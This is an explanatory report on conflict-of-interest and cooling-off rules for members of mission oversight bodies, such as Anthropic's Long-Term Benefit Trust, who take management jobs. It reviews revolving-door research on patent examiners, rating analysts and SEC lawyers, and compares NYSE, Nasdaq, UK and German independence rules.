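# Conflict Rules for Members of Mission Oversight Bodies Who Move into Company Management

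## Oversight bodies, management and the move between them

In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-seat body meant to hold the AI company Anthropic to its public mission, and became the company's first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had been a trustee since January. Anthropic said the Trust would select a successor under its normal process.

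Many organisations have an oversight body, a group with formal power to supervise, appoint or check management. Management here means the paid executives who run the organisation day to day and answer to that body. The board of directors is the familiar example. Some oversight bodies, called mission oversight bodies, protect a stated purpose, such as relieving poverty or developing a technology safely, alongside or instead of the owners' financial interests. Members of both kinds sometimes take jobs with the management they oversee. They know the organisation, the executives know them, and in a specialised field few other candidates may be as well prepared. But a member who might soon work for management has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

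### What the bodies do

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors and can remove its members, the board chooses and oversees the chief executive, and the executives hire everyone else, as Anthropic explained in 2023 when it described its own structure. According to the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, a board selects the chief executive and sometimes other senior executives, monitors them, oversees their pay, replaces them when necessary and plans for their succession. It also guides strategy and reviews budgets, large investments and acquisitions. In many countries a single board contains both executives and outside members, so the chief executive may sit on the board that judges his or her work. The OECD therefore wants enough members who are independent of management, and it regards having a chair who is not the chief executive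 as good practice.

An audit committee is a group of board members who oversee financial reporting and internal controls and deal with the outside auditor. The OECD considers it good practice for the company's internal auditors to report to them as well. The committee's influence comes from access to information that management might prefer to present in its own way. It does not hire or dismiss executives. Other committees often handle appointments and pay, while the full board normally stays responsible for the decisions.

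In Germany and some other countries, a management board of executives runs the company, and a separate supervisory board with no executives on it oversees them. At Daimler Truck, for instance, the shareholders' meeting elects half of the supervisory board, and nobody may belong to both boards. Only the supervisory board can appoint or dismiss executives, as the Frankfurt School, a German business school, notes in its overview of the system. It appoints them for up to five years at a time, sets their pay and can require its consent for certain kinds of transaction. It can dismiss them only for a grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders.

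Charities have no owners. Their trustees (many American charities call them directors) govern the organisation for its charitable purpose. If a charity has paid staff, the trustees normally approve the budget, appoint the chief executive and set the chief executive's salary, and they can end the appointment. They often choose their own successors. Any outside supervision usually comes from a public authority such as a charity regulator or a US state attorney general.

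An owner-foundation is a foundation with enough votes in a company to choose its board. One example is Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Such a foundation has power over executives through the directors it elects, and that power depends more on votes or appointment rights than on its financial stake. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds 26% of the equity in the company behind ChatGPT but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

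In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property for a purpose instead of for particular people. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust that holds a special class of shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, these shares carry no economic rights but generally allow the Trust to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees do not hire executives or set their pay. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes how they advise executives, especially on AI's risks and its effects on society.

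These differences matter when an overseer wants a job in management. A German supervisory board appoints the management board, so a member who wants a seat on it has to persuade fellow overseers. At a foundation or purpose trust that acts only through a company's board, the executives can make the offer, and the favour then comes from the people whose conduct the overseer has to judge. Regular advisory contact also gives overseers and executives time to form a view of each other.

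### Conflicts of interest and the terms for handling them

A conflict of interest exists when someone who must exercise judgement on behalf of others has a private interest that could sway that judgement. Having a conflict does not imply misconduct, since an overseer with one can still decide every question correctly. The kind at issue here is the job-prospect conflict, which arises when an overseer hopes for, is discussing or has accepted a job with the organisation they oversee.

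Such a person usually owes a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interest of those whose affairs they look after. For board members, the OECD divides this into a duty of care, which requires them to be well informed and to act diligently and in good faith, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves. A job-prospect conflict threatens loyalty most directly, but it can also weaken care, since the easiest way to be lenient is to stop asking questions. In a purpose trust, the duty attaches to a purpose rather than to a person who could complain of a breach.

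Independence means freedom from ties to management that could sway judgement. It is also a legal status with defined tests, which the OECD observes are often set out in national codes and stock exchange rules as detailed lists of disqualifying ties. These typically include employment, business dealings and family relationships. A member's undisclosed hope of a management job is much harder to include in such a list.

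Nasdaq also exempts controlled companies, in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, from some independence rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over its board and has used the exemption to put its president on its nominating committee. An outside body's control over the board has thus allowed an executive to take part in selecting directors.

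Three more terms describe ways of handling a conflict. Recusal means withdrawing from both the discussion and the decision on a matter in which one has a conflict, so a member who stays in the room and only abstains from the vote has not fully recused themselves. A waiting period, or cooling-off period, is a fixed time after leaving an oversight role during which a person may not take a given job. It would, for example, prevent a departing trustee from immediately becoming an executive. A look-back period is the time that must pass after a past tie, such as employment, before a person can count as independent, so a departing executive could not immediately count as an independent director.

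### Four directions of movement

Moving from an oversight body into management is one of four arrangements that blur the line between oversight and management, and the rules written for the other three may not fit it.

A manager who becomes an overseer may have to judge their own past decisions or colleagues they hired. The OECD advises caution where a company traditionally makes the retiring head of its management board the chair of its supervisory board. German law goes further and bars a listed company's former management board members from its supervisory board for two years, unless shareholders with more than 25% of the votes nominate them. It imposes no equivalent waiting period on supervisory board members who want to become executives.

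An overseer who leaves for a rival company may take confidential knowledge along. This may harm the organisation left behind, but its management did not offer the new job, so the overseer had no special reason to be lenient with it beforehand. Duties of confidence and restrictions on working for competitors are the natural response. They would do little about an overseer who joins management at the same organisation, where management may already be entitled to much of the same information.

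Holding both roles at once is normal on a single board, where the chief executive is often a director. German law forbids it, except that a supervisory board may appoint one of its members to the management board as a stand-in for up to a year, during which that member may not act as a supervisor. Overlap also occurs between a foundation and its company. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." That conflict is lasting, but anyone can see it by comparing the two boards' membership lists. A conflict created by the prospect of a management job may last only a few months and become visible when it is nearly over.

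### Before, during and after

An invented example shows how the conflict changes over time. A trust with five trustees appoints the board of a water company and must protect the local river. One trustee, a hydrologist named Marta, would like to work for the company, though nobody has offered her a job. In March the executives ask the trustees for their view on postponing a new treatment plant by two years. Marta would once have asked for the pollution data, but now she lets the plan pass. She has no letter or meeting to disclose, and she may not notice that she has been less strict with the executives.

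In June the chief executive telephones Marta to ask whether she would consider becoming head of environmental policy. She now has a specific, dated event to report. At the time, the trustees are deciding whether to replace a director who backed the delay. Three of them, including Marta, want to replace him and two do not. If she changes her vote, her colleagues cannot tell whether the possible job influenced her. Recusal is the correct response to the conflict, but in a body this small it can decide the outcome. If she recuses herself, the trustees split two against two and the director stays, as the chief executive wanted.

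Marta starts her new job in September. She knows which trustees worry about the river and what would push them to act, and she can use that knowledge to advise the executives. Two of the trustees are her friends and will find it awkward to oppose a plan she presents. Her old seat is empty, so the deadlock continues until the others agree on a successor.

Disclosure and recusal could have helped from June onward, but not in March. A waiting period could have helped earlier, because Marta would have had less reason to be lenient in the spring if she could not take the job for a year or two. It would also let some of her inside knowledge become outdated. The empty seat is a separate problem that only appointing a successor quickly can solve. All of this assumes that Marta did soften in March. Another trustee in her position might have become stricter, to prove to herself that the job made no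 difference.

### Why mission oversight bodies are more exposed

Ordinary boards face the same conflict, but most have more members, so one departure matters less. The Frankfurt School found an average of 15.5 members on German supervisory boards in a 2023 study, compared with 11 on American boards and 10 on British ones. One departure removes a fifth of a full five-seat trust and an eleventh of an average American board. Cuéllar's former seat was still open on 21 October 2026, when an appointment to a different vacancy brought Anthropic's Trust back to four members, by Kahn's account. A small body also depends more on each member. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, described the choice of five trustees to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

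Shareholders who think a director has become too friendly with management can, in principle, elect someone else. Many mission bodies have no such electorate. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, the trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. The description also mentions "failsafe" provisions that would let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the forum writer loops, found nothing in the company's pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues from the later listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that reading is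 right, the people who hold this outside check on the trustees include the company's own chief executive and president, who would be poorly placed to object that a trustee had been too kind to management.

The rules that keep trustees disinterested can also widen the financial gap between remaining a trustee and becoming an executive. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when the economist Ben Bernanke joined them in July. This removes the temptation to favour the share price, but a trustee who becomes an executive may gain a financial stake for the first time, whereas an ordinary director, often paid partly in shares, already has one.

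Finally, a mission rarely has a numerical measure of success. If a commercial board is lenient with poor executives, the effects may eventually show in the profits or the share price, though these are crude measures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. Its listing documents define that benefit as developing and looking after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. No quarterly figure measures whether the trustees pressed hard enough for that. A trustee who approves of a risky decision may have been lenient or may have judged the risk worth taking, and an outsider would need to know what was said in the meeting to tell which. The Trust does not have to make any public filings, as loops points out.

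## Can the prospect of a job change how someone oversees?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a trustee has been lenient with management, so researchers have looked for the effect of job prospects in occupations that leave a record of each decision. Patent examiners, credit analysts and government lawyers all judge companies, and many later take jobs with those companies or with the firms that represent them, a pattern economists call the revolving door.

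The prospect of a company job weakens oversight only if four conditions hold. The job must be worth much more to the overseer than the oversight post. The overseer must expect an offer, or at least hope for one. Going easy on the company must make an offer more likely. And the overseer must respond to this incentive, knowingly or not. Even if one of these conditions fails, the move may still look bad and leave a seat empty.

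Economists call it capture when overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. In the rival account, skill-signalling, overseers also want jobs at the companies they oversee, but employers hire for ability, so overseers improve their chances by being visibly good at oversight, which often means being tough.

### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose an overseer can either be strict with management or go easy on it. A waiting period makes going easy less rewarding in two ways. The overseer gets the job later, and most people value a later reward less. The offer may also lapse in the meantime, because the company fills the post, replaces its chief executive or loses interest. So:

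gain from leniency = rise in the chance of an offer × extra value of the job × discount for delay × chance that the offer survives the wait

The overseer weighs this gain against the drawbacks of leniency, such as a bad conscience and the risk that colleagues notice, and goes easy if the gain is larger.

All the numbers in this example are invented. An executive job would pay the overseer $1 million a year more than any alternative for four years, so its extra value is $4 million. Being lenient raises the overseer's chance of an offer from 10% to 15%. The overseer values a reward 10% less for each year of delay, and an offer has a 60% chance of remaining available each year.

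| Waiting period | Discount for delay | Chance that the offer survives | Gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | $200,000 |
| One year | 0.90 | 0.60 | $108,000 |
| Two years | 0.81 | 0.36 | $58,320 |

If the overseer puts the cost of leniency at $80,000, a one-year wait is too short to change the overseer's behavior, but a two-year wait is long enough. Most of the reduction in the gain from the job comes from the risk that the offer lapses. If the company promised to keep the job open, only the delay would reduce the gain, which would still be $162,000 after two years.

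The result is just as sensitive to the assumed five-point rise in the chance of an offer. If leniency added only one point, the gain would be $40,000 even with no waiting period, and the overseer would stay strict. If strictness won offers instead, the prospect of a job would encourage strictness, and a waiting period would weaken that incentive.

Few people would consciously make this calculation, and they don't need to. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that bribery requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The prospect of a job can influence an overseer without one, because both sides can tell from past hiring and industry customs what to expect from each other.

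### What the job is worth and who can see it coming

After two years, an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year. A law firm may start a patent attorney on as much as $160,000, according to *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018).

Some officials also give up pay to keep outside jobs within reach. US federal officials whose base salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency on behalf of others for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, searched nearly 22 million payroll records and found salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 of 166 agencies. They estimate that about half the staff at those agencies were willing to forgo some pay to stay under it, up to about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. The US Securities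 and Exchange Commission (SEC) was exempt from the rule until 2014, and its salaries clustered only after the exemption ended.

These officials were planning their careers around jobs that nobody had yet offered them. But the other 133 agencies showed no clear clustering, and an official's willingness to turn down a pay rise doesn't show that they would drop a prosecution.

The appeal of a management job to a part-time trustee depends on their other options, and the fee for the seat is only a small part of those. A professor near retirement may have few other well-paid options, while a senior lawyer may already earn as much as an executive.

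In some occupations, job offers are common enough that anyone could expect one. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's. Of these, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that brought deals to Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found that 31% of 336 SEC trial lawyers had left for private law firms.

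Comparable figures for boards are harder to find. Jenter and Cziraki report that more than 80% of new chief executives are current or former employees or board members of the company. That figure includes promoted employees, so it does not show how likely an outside director is to become chief executive, but it does suggest that boards prefer people they already know.

*Recruiting the CEO from the Board* (Hoitash and Mkrtchyan, 2018) compared planned and unplanned appointments of directors as chief executive. Companies that had planned the succession did about as well afterwards as other companies. When the board appointed a director as a quick fix, the share price fell on the news, performance worsened and the new chief executive left sooner. A director in a planned succession may have known for a long time that they might get the job, whereas one chosen in an emergency had little time to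 be swayed by the prospect. The study measured how companies fared after the appointment and did not test how strictly the director had overseen the previous chief executive.

A director who wants to be chief executive may have a reason to be too harsh on the current one, because the job opens only when that person leaves. By contrast, a trustee who hopes for a different executive post depends on the goodwill of the chief executive, who may decide whether to create it. Evidence about directors who become chief executive is therefore a poor guide to how such a trustee would behave.

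### Leniency towards a future employer

The most detailed evidence for capture comes from a study of patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within specialised units, so examiners cannot pick a favoured firm's best applications. Supervisors must sign off on decisions but rarely review them closely.

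Examiners granted 63% of all applications. Those who later joined a law firm had granted that firm's applications 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than other firms', depending on the statistical controls. During examination, applicants usually have to add about 65 words to their broadest claim, which narrows the patent, but future employers had to add 11.5 to 13.9 fewer. Later patents cited the patents that examiners granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

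Several further results make it less likely that examiners were lenient towards their future employers only because they admired the firms' work, which could also have made them want to join. Examiners who later left were also lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might plausibly have looked for work. The effect averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years, as one would expect if examiners were responding to their chances of an offer. Those who left also favoured firms near the universities they had attended, where graduates often look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

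Credit analysts provide a second case. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who moved to companies they had rated, measuring how far their ratings diverged from those of other agencies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before the move, but the researchers found no sign that they did the same for other companies. The inflated ratings also became a poorer guide to credit quality, judged by market prices. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

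Equity analysts, who forecast share prices, show a similar pattern. *It's Showtime*, a study of analysts' conduct on company conference calls, summarises work by Lourie on analysts who joined a company they had covered. In the year before the move, they tended to set higher price targets for the company, write more reports about it and be more pessimistic about its competitors. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, notes that equity analysts are also more optimistic about companies that later appoint them as independent directors. This is one of the few findings that involve a board seat, although the seat was the reward rather than the oversight role being left.

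Menon and Williams studied a later stage, when an auditor has already joined the client. They found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments beyond what the company's business would explain. Auditors could be deferring to a former colleague, or the former partner could know what they will accept. Companies with more aggressive accounting might also be more eager to hire former audit partners.

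### The case that jobs reward skill and toughness

Kempf's study of Moody's is the best-known evidence on the other side. It covers 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans sold to investors) from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's later revised the ratings, so Kempf could measure an analyst's accuracy by the size of those revisions.

An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time was 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious bank, a rise of 5.5 percentage points. Kempf tested whether the prospect of such a job itself improved accuracy by looking at moments when an analyst's chances of leaving changed for outside reasons, such as a jump in demand for bankers. A rise of one standard deviation in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. If the prospect does improve accuracy, stopping analysts from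 moving to banks could make ratings worse.

The same study also contains evidence of capture. Optimism in general did not improve an analyst's prospects, but optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. In an earlier version, Kempf found that analysts who moved to banks outperformed their colleagues except on securities from their future employers. These findings fit with Cornaggia and colleagues' results: the analysts were good at their work except when it involved firms that might hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann found a similar pattern among patent examiners: patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall, but those they granted to future employers received far fewer.

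The evidence on SEC lawyers seems to support skill-signalling more directly. deHaan and colleagues examined 284 civil cases about false accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages when a case involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from those who stayed.

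The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. A future employer at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Such firms may well want lawyers who know how to build a tough case. But some measures of enforcement were weaker for lawyers based in Washington, close to the agency's leadership, and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, perhaps because contacts matter more than skill in those settings.

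The study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. The researchers acknowledge that a lawyer who persuaded colleagues not to pursue a company would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

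Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied bank regulators' careers using profiles on professional networking sites. They found that more people moved between regulators and banks, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, we might expect fewer moves at such times. Tracy reports in *What Drives the Revolving Door Between the Government and Wall Street?* that the researchers suggest some people join regulators to "get schooled in the new complexity" and then sell that knowledge. But senior people may not keep their profiles up to date, as Pathe observed for the American broadcaster PBS. The study also tracked job moves, not individual decisions, so it could easily have missed a lenient minority.

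*When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) likewise found that equity analysts who left to work for investors tended to be the more accurate ones. After they left, share prices reflected information less well, particularly for complex companies and those with few other analysts. Even a move that rewards good work can therefore harm the public.

### When each account should hold

How the prospect of a job affects oversight depends largely on why the employer is hiring. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, a regulator can build up technical knowledge or useful contacts. If employers want the knowledge, overseers have a reason to learn their job thoroughly and apply the rules vigorously, but if employers want influence over the agency, overseers have a reason to stay friendly with everyone.

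It also matters whether the future employer is the party under scrutiny. Favouritism turned up most clearly where the overseer's decision affected that employer itself. The SEC lawyers prosecuted companies and then went to work for law firms. A large penalty hurt the defendant but need not have hurt the law firm, and it may have shown how useful the lawyer would be. But a patent examiner's refusal directly disappoints the law firm that filed the application, and a bank loses business if an analyst marks down its deals.

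Finally, someone has to be able to recognise good work. Later corrections revealed which Moody's analysts had been accurate, and court filings show how hard an SEC lawyer pressed. It is harder for overseers to build a reputation for skill when their decisions are private or take decades to judge, but the employer can still easily observe their manner towards it.

Some of the disagreement between studies therefore reflects differences between the jobs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly contrasts evidence of capture at the US patent office with more favourable findings at other US agencies. An average across all these findings would be a poor guide to any particular oversight body.

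### What waiting periods have achieved

The 2014 change at the SEC is the nearest thing to a direct test. It extended the one-year restriction on contact, which had not previously applied to SEC staff, to those paid above the salary threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared 609 enforcement lawyers within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. If the prospect of outside jobs encourages leniency, lawyers who lost some of their access to such jobs should have become tougher. They did become tougher relative to colleagues below the threshold, bringing more enforcement actions, asking more often for a freeze on defendants' assets and filing more contested cases.

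This is evidence that capture occurs and that restrictions help, but the lawyers who stayed above the threshold may have been tough in any case because they had little interest in leaving. Few remained above it after the change, when 94% of the lawyers in the sample were just below the threshold, compared with 64% before. The comparison controls for office, year and length of service, but not for a lawyer's ambitions.

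Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to estimate the effect of other policies. In it, extending the restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5%, and abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7%. The estimates vary between versions of the paper. *Closing the Revolving Door*, the Drexel LeBow business school's summary of another version, puts the effect of abolition at almost 3%. The estimated effects are all small, partly because officials can avoid the rule by keeping their salaries down.

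The model also treats the restriction as the loss of one year's outside earnings from a whole career. This resembles the case above, where the company keeps the job open and delay is the only deterrent. The actual rule also lets former officials start work at once, as long as they advise behind the scenes. A rule that barred a trustee from taking the job at all could have a much larger effect if there were a real chance that the offer would lapse. None of these studies measures how often offers lapse.

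Stronger monitoring looked far more effective in the same model. Doubling the cost of leniency, for example by making discovery more likely, cut leniency by 50.2%, but it also reduced the number of people willing to work for the agencies by 4.1%. The size of the cut depends a good deal on the assumption that the cost rises with the square of leniency, which means that doubling the cost roughly halves the leniency people choose. The model also does not specify how an agency would double the cost in practice, which would be difficult where nobody agrees on which decisions are lenient.

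Real waiting periods have a mixed record. The same paper summarises three earlier studies:

- Law and Long found that restrictions on American public utility commissioners held down industrial electricity prices for a time but did not affect household prices. Commissioners also served shorter terms.
- Strickland found that longer waits for state legislators did not significantly reduce the share who became lobbyists.
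- Cain and Drutman found that a one-year ban on some congressional staff reduced the share of them who became lobbyists, while demand grew for staff outside the ban.

According to PoliSciData's summary of Elisa Wirsching's 2025 article *Sorting for K Street*, congressional staff adjust their employment to avoid restrictions that depend on earnings. A mission oversight body could avoid that particular problem by applying the same rule to every member, regardless of earnings.

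Waiting periods can also deter people from serving. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared US state legislatures as states adopted such laws at different times. After adoption, fewer new candidates stood for office and sitting legislators were less likely to leave, so more elections went uncontested. Independents and moderates were especially likely to be deterred. Trustees do not run for election, and many are too late in their careers to care about a later executive job. But losing even two or three candidates would matter for a body that needs specialists in a small field.

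Another benefit of a wait is that inside connections fade. In *Working for the Revolving Door*, Bils and Judd (2025) modelled the careers of lobbyists who had left government and concluded that their contacts lose value as former colleagues also leave. If trustees serve short terms, most of a former member's colleagues could be replaced during a two-year wait, but on a body whose members stay for a decade, the wait would change very little.

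### From examiners and analysts to a part-time trustee

A trustee is in some ways like a patent examiner. Both have wide discretion and little outside review, and both deal personally with people who could offer them a better-paid job. Examiners and applicants can discuss a case in person or by phone, and the patent office does not require a record of these conversations.

The comparison with Moody's analysts is more worrying than Kempf's headline result suggests. Analysts could build a reputation on many banks' deals while being generous to one bank. A trustee who hopes to join the organisation oversees only that organisation, and so has no large body of disinterested work to offset the favours. The relevant finding for such a trustee is that optimism about a bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job there.

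A trustee could still signal skill to the executives, who see the trustee at work even if the public does not. A sensible chief executive might prefer to hire someone who reads the documents and asks hard questions rather than a flatterer. The trustee would then have a reason to prepare well, and perhaps also to give way on the few votes that management cares about most. Someone watching the meetings could see the diligence and miss the concessions. A company may also want to hire someone the public regards as independent, but a trustee with that reputation has probably earned it elsewhere, such as in a court or a university.

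The prospect of a job should influence trustees less than examiners. Examiners are often early in their careers and can expect several firms to be hiring, while trustees tend to be established, with other income and a reputation to protect. Trustees also decide as a group, so colleagues may notice a change in someone's behaviour. But group decisions can make a favour feel harmless. If a plan would pass by four votes to one, the dissenting trustee can support it instead and please the executives without changing the outcome.

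The effect sizes cannot be applied directly to a trust. Researchers could detect a shift of about ten percentage points among examiners because they had a million decisions to compare. A trust may make only a few important decisions in a year, and a bias of that size might not alter any of them. If it did alter one, such as the choice of a director, the consequences could last for years.

Honest agreement is also harder to rule out. Someone who shares the executives' view of the mission will tend to approve their plans, and is also someone they would like to employ. For examiners, differences between hiring years and between locations helped separate such agreement from the effect of a job prospect, but a five-seat trust offers no such comparisons. If a trustee simply agrees with management, a waiting period would postpone the job without making the earlier oversight any stricter.

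## When a director counts as independent

Company law rarely makes a director wait before becoming an executive, but a director who makes the move no longer counts as independent. Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, places almost no restrictions on the move. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, a director may resign at any time by written or electronic notice, normally with immediate effect. The company then chooses its officers as its bylaws provide or its board decides.

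A director who takes an executive job does not have to leave the board. The employment contract is then between the company and one of its own directors, and the other directors can protect it from a lawsuit over the conflict by approving it in good faith with knowledge of the material facts. The statute also lets companies set qualifications for directors and the procedure for choosing officers, so a company could probably write a waiting period into its bylaws, but nothing requires it to.

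### The stock exchange tests

Independent status matters most for listed companies. The New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE (2026), requires most of them to have a majority of independent directors and to reserve the audit, pay and nominating committees for independent directors. Under its rule 303A.02, the board must first decide that a director has no material relationship with the company. The director must also pass a set of bright-line tests, which have fixed thresholds and leave little to judgement. The main ones disqualify a director if:

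- the company employs the director or has done so in the last three years, or has employed a close relative as an executive officer in that time;
- the director or a close relative received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, apart from board fees and deferred pay for earlier work;
- the director works for a business whose dealings with the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years.

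Owning shares, even many, does not disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. The three-year period was a compromise. The exchange had proposed five years in April 2003, according to FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards*.

Nasdaq's rule 5605 has the same three-year look-back and $120,000 limit. Its threshold for business dealings is $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq also requires the board to find that a director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement.

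The exchanges differ more over directors who fill in as executives. During the stint, such a director works for the company and cannot count as independent. Afterwards, the NYSE disregards the job and its pay, however long the stint lasted. This exception once covered only an interim chair or chief executive, and the Federal Register (2004) records the exchange's proposal to extend it to every executive officer. Nasdaq disregards the stint only if it lasted no more than a year. An interim executive who helped prepare the financial statements must also stay off Nasdaq companies' audit committees for three years. Cooley's *Proposed Nasdaq tweaks to independence definition* described this condition when the exchange proposed the rule.

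The NYSE's version can have odd results. A director who spent one month as a junior employee fails the test for three years, while one who spent eighteen months as interim chief executive can pass it the day after handing over, provided the board finds no material relationship.

Audit committee members face stricter limits on payments from the company. Under Rule 10A-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, they may not accept any consulting, advisory or similar fee from the company beyond their pay for board work. A $5,000 consulting contract is well within the NYSE's general limit, but it would disqualify an audit committee member. A fee paid to the member's spouse, or to a law firm or bank in which the member is a partner, would also disqualify them. However, the rule covers only current ties. The SEC expected the exchanges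 to add look-back periods, as FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* explains.

If audit committee members lose their independence for reasons outside their reasonable control, exchanges may let them stay on the committee until the next annual meeting or for a year, whichever comes first. A member who has accepted a job with management would be very unlikely to qualify, because taking the job was the member's choice.

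### The British code

The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) lists several circumstances likely to impair a director's independence, including employment by the company in the last five years, any pay beyond the director's fee, a material business relationship in the last three years and more than nine years on the board. None of these automatically disqualifies a director. Companies must comply with the Code's provisions or explain why they have not, so a board can call a recent employee independent if it gives clear reasons. Under the Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024, last updated December 2026), a good enough explanation counts as compliance. The Council leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory.

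The Code also discourages a chief executive from becoming chair of the same company. A board that wants to make an exception should consult major shareholders first and publish its reasons. The Code has no matching provision for a chair or other outside director who wants to become chief executive, although outside directors have "a prime role" in appointing executives.

German law goes further than the exchanges' rules or the British code by keeping the roles of overseer and executive separate, but like them, it has no waiting period for overseers who become executives.

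| Rules | Wait after ordinary employment | Service as a temporary executive | Wait before an overseer can join management |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | Three years before counting as independent | Disregarded afterwards, with no time limit | None |
| Nasdaq | Three years before counting as independent | Disregarded afterwards if it lasted no more than a year | None |
| UK Code | Five years, unless the board explains otherwise | No special exception | None |
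| German law | Two years before a listed company's former management board member can join its supervisory board, with an exception for nominees of large shareholders | Up to one year, with no supervisory work meanwhile | None, but nobody may hold both seats |

### Companies with a controlling holder

Controlled companies, where one holder or group has most of the votes, can opt out of many of the independence rules. The NYSE exempts them from needing an independent board majority and independent nominating and pay committees, and Nasdaq has a similar exemption. Both exchanges still require an independent audit committee. An NYSE company that stops being controlled has a year to form an independent board majority.

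The exemption makes most sense when the controller is an investor, who has a financial reason to watch the executives and enough votes to replace the directors. It is harder to justify when the controller is a mission oversight body, as at Anthropic, which uses Nasdaq's exemption. The company then relies heavily on that body to keep management in check, but the exchanges test only the company's directors for independence, so a trustee who sits on the outside body and not on the board never has to pass a test.

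### How Delaware's courts judge independence

Delaware's judges have traditionally looked well beyond such lists. When a shareholder challenges a decision, they ask whether a particular director could be impartial towards a particular person, and they consider friendship, gratitude and career as well as money. In 2003 the state's Court of Chancery was not persuaded that two Stanford professors could independently investigate fellow directors of the software company Oracle, because some of those directors had close ties to Stanford, including as donors. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, because he had risen to a senior post under the family that ran the company, and the family had helped get a college building named after him.

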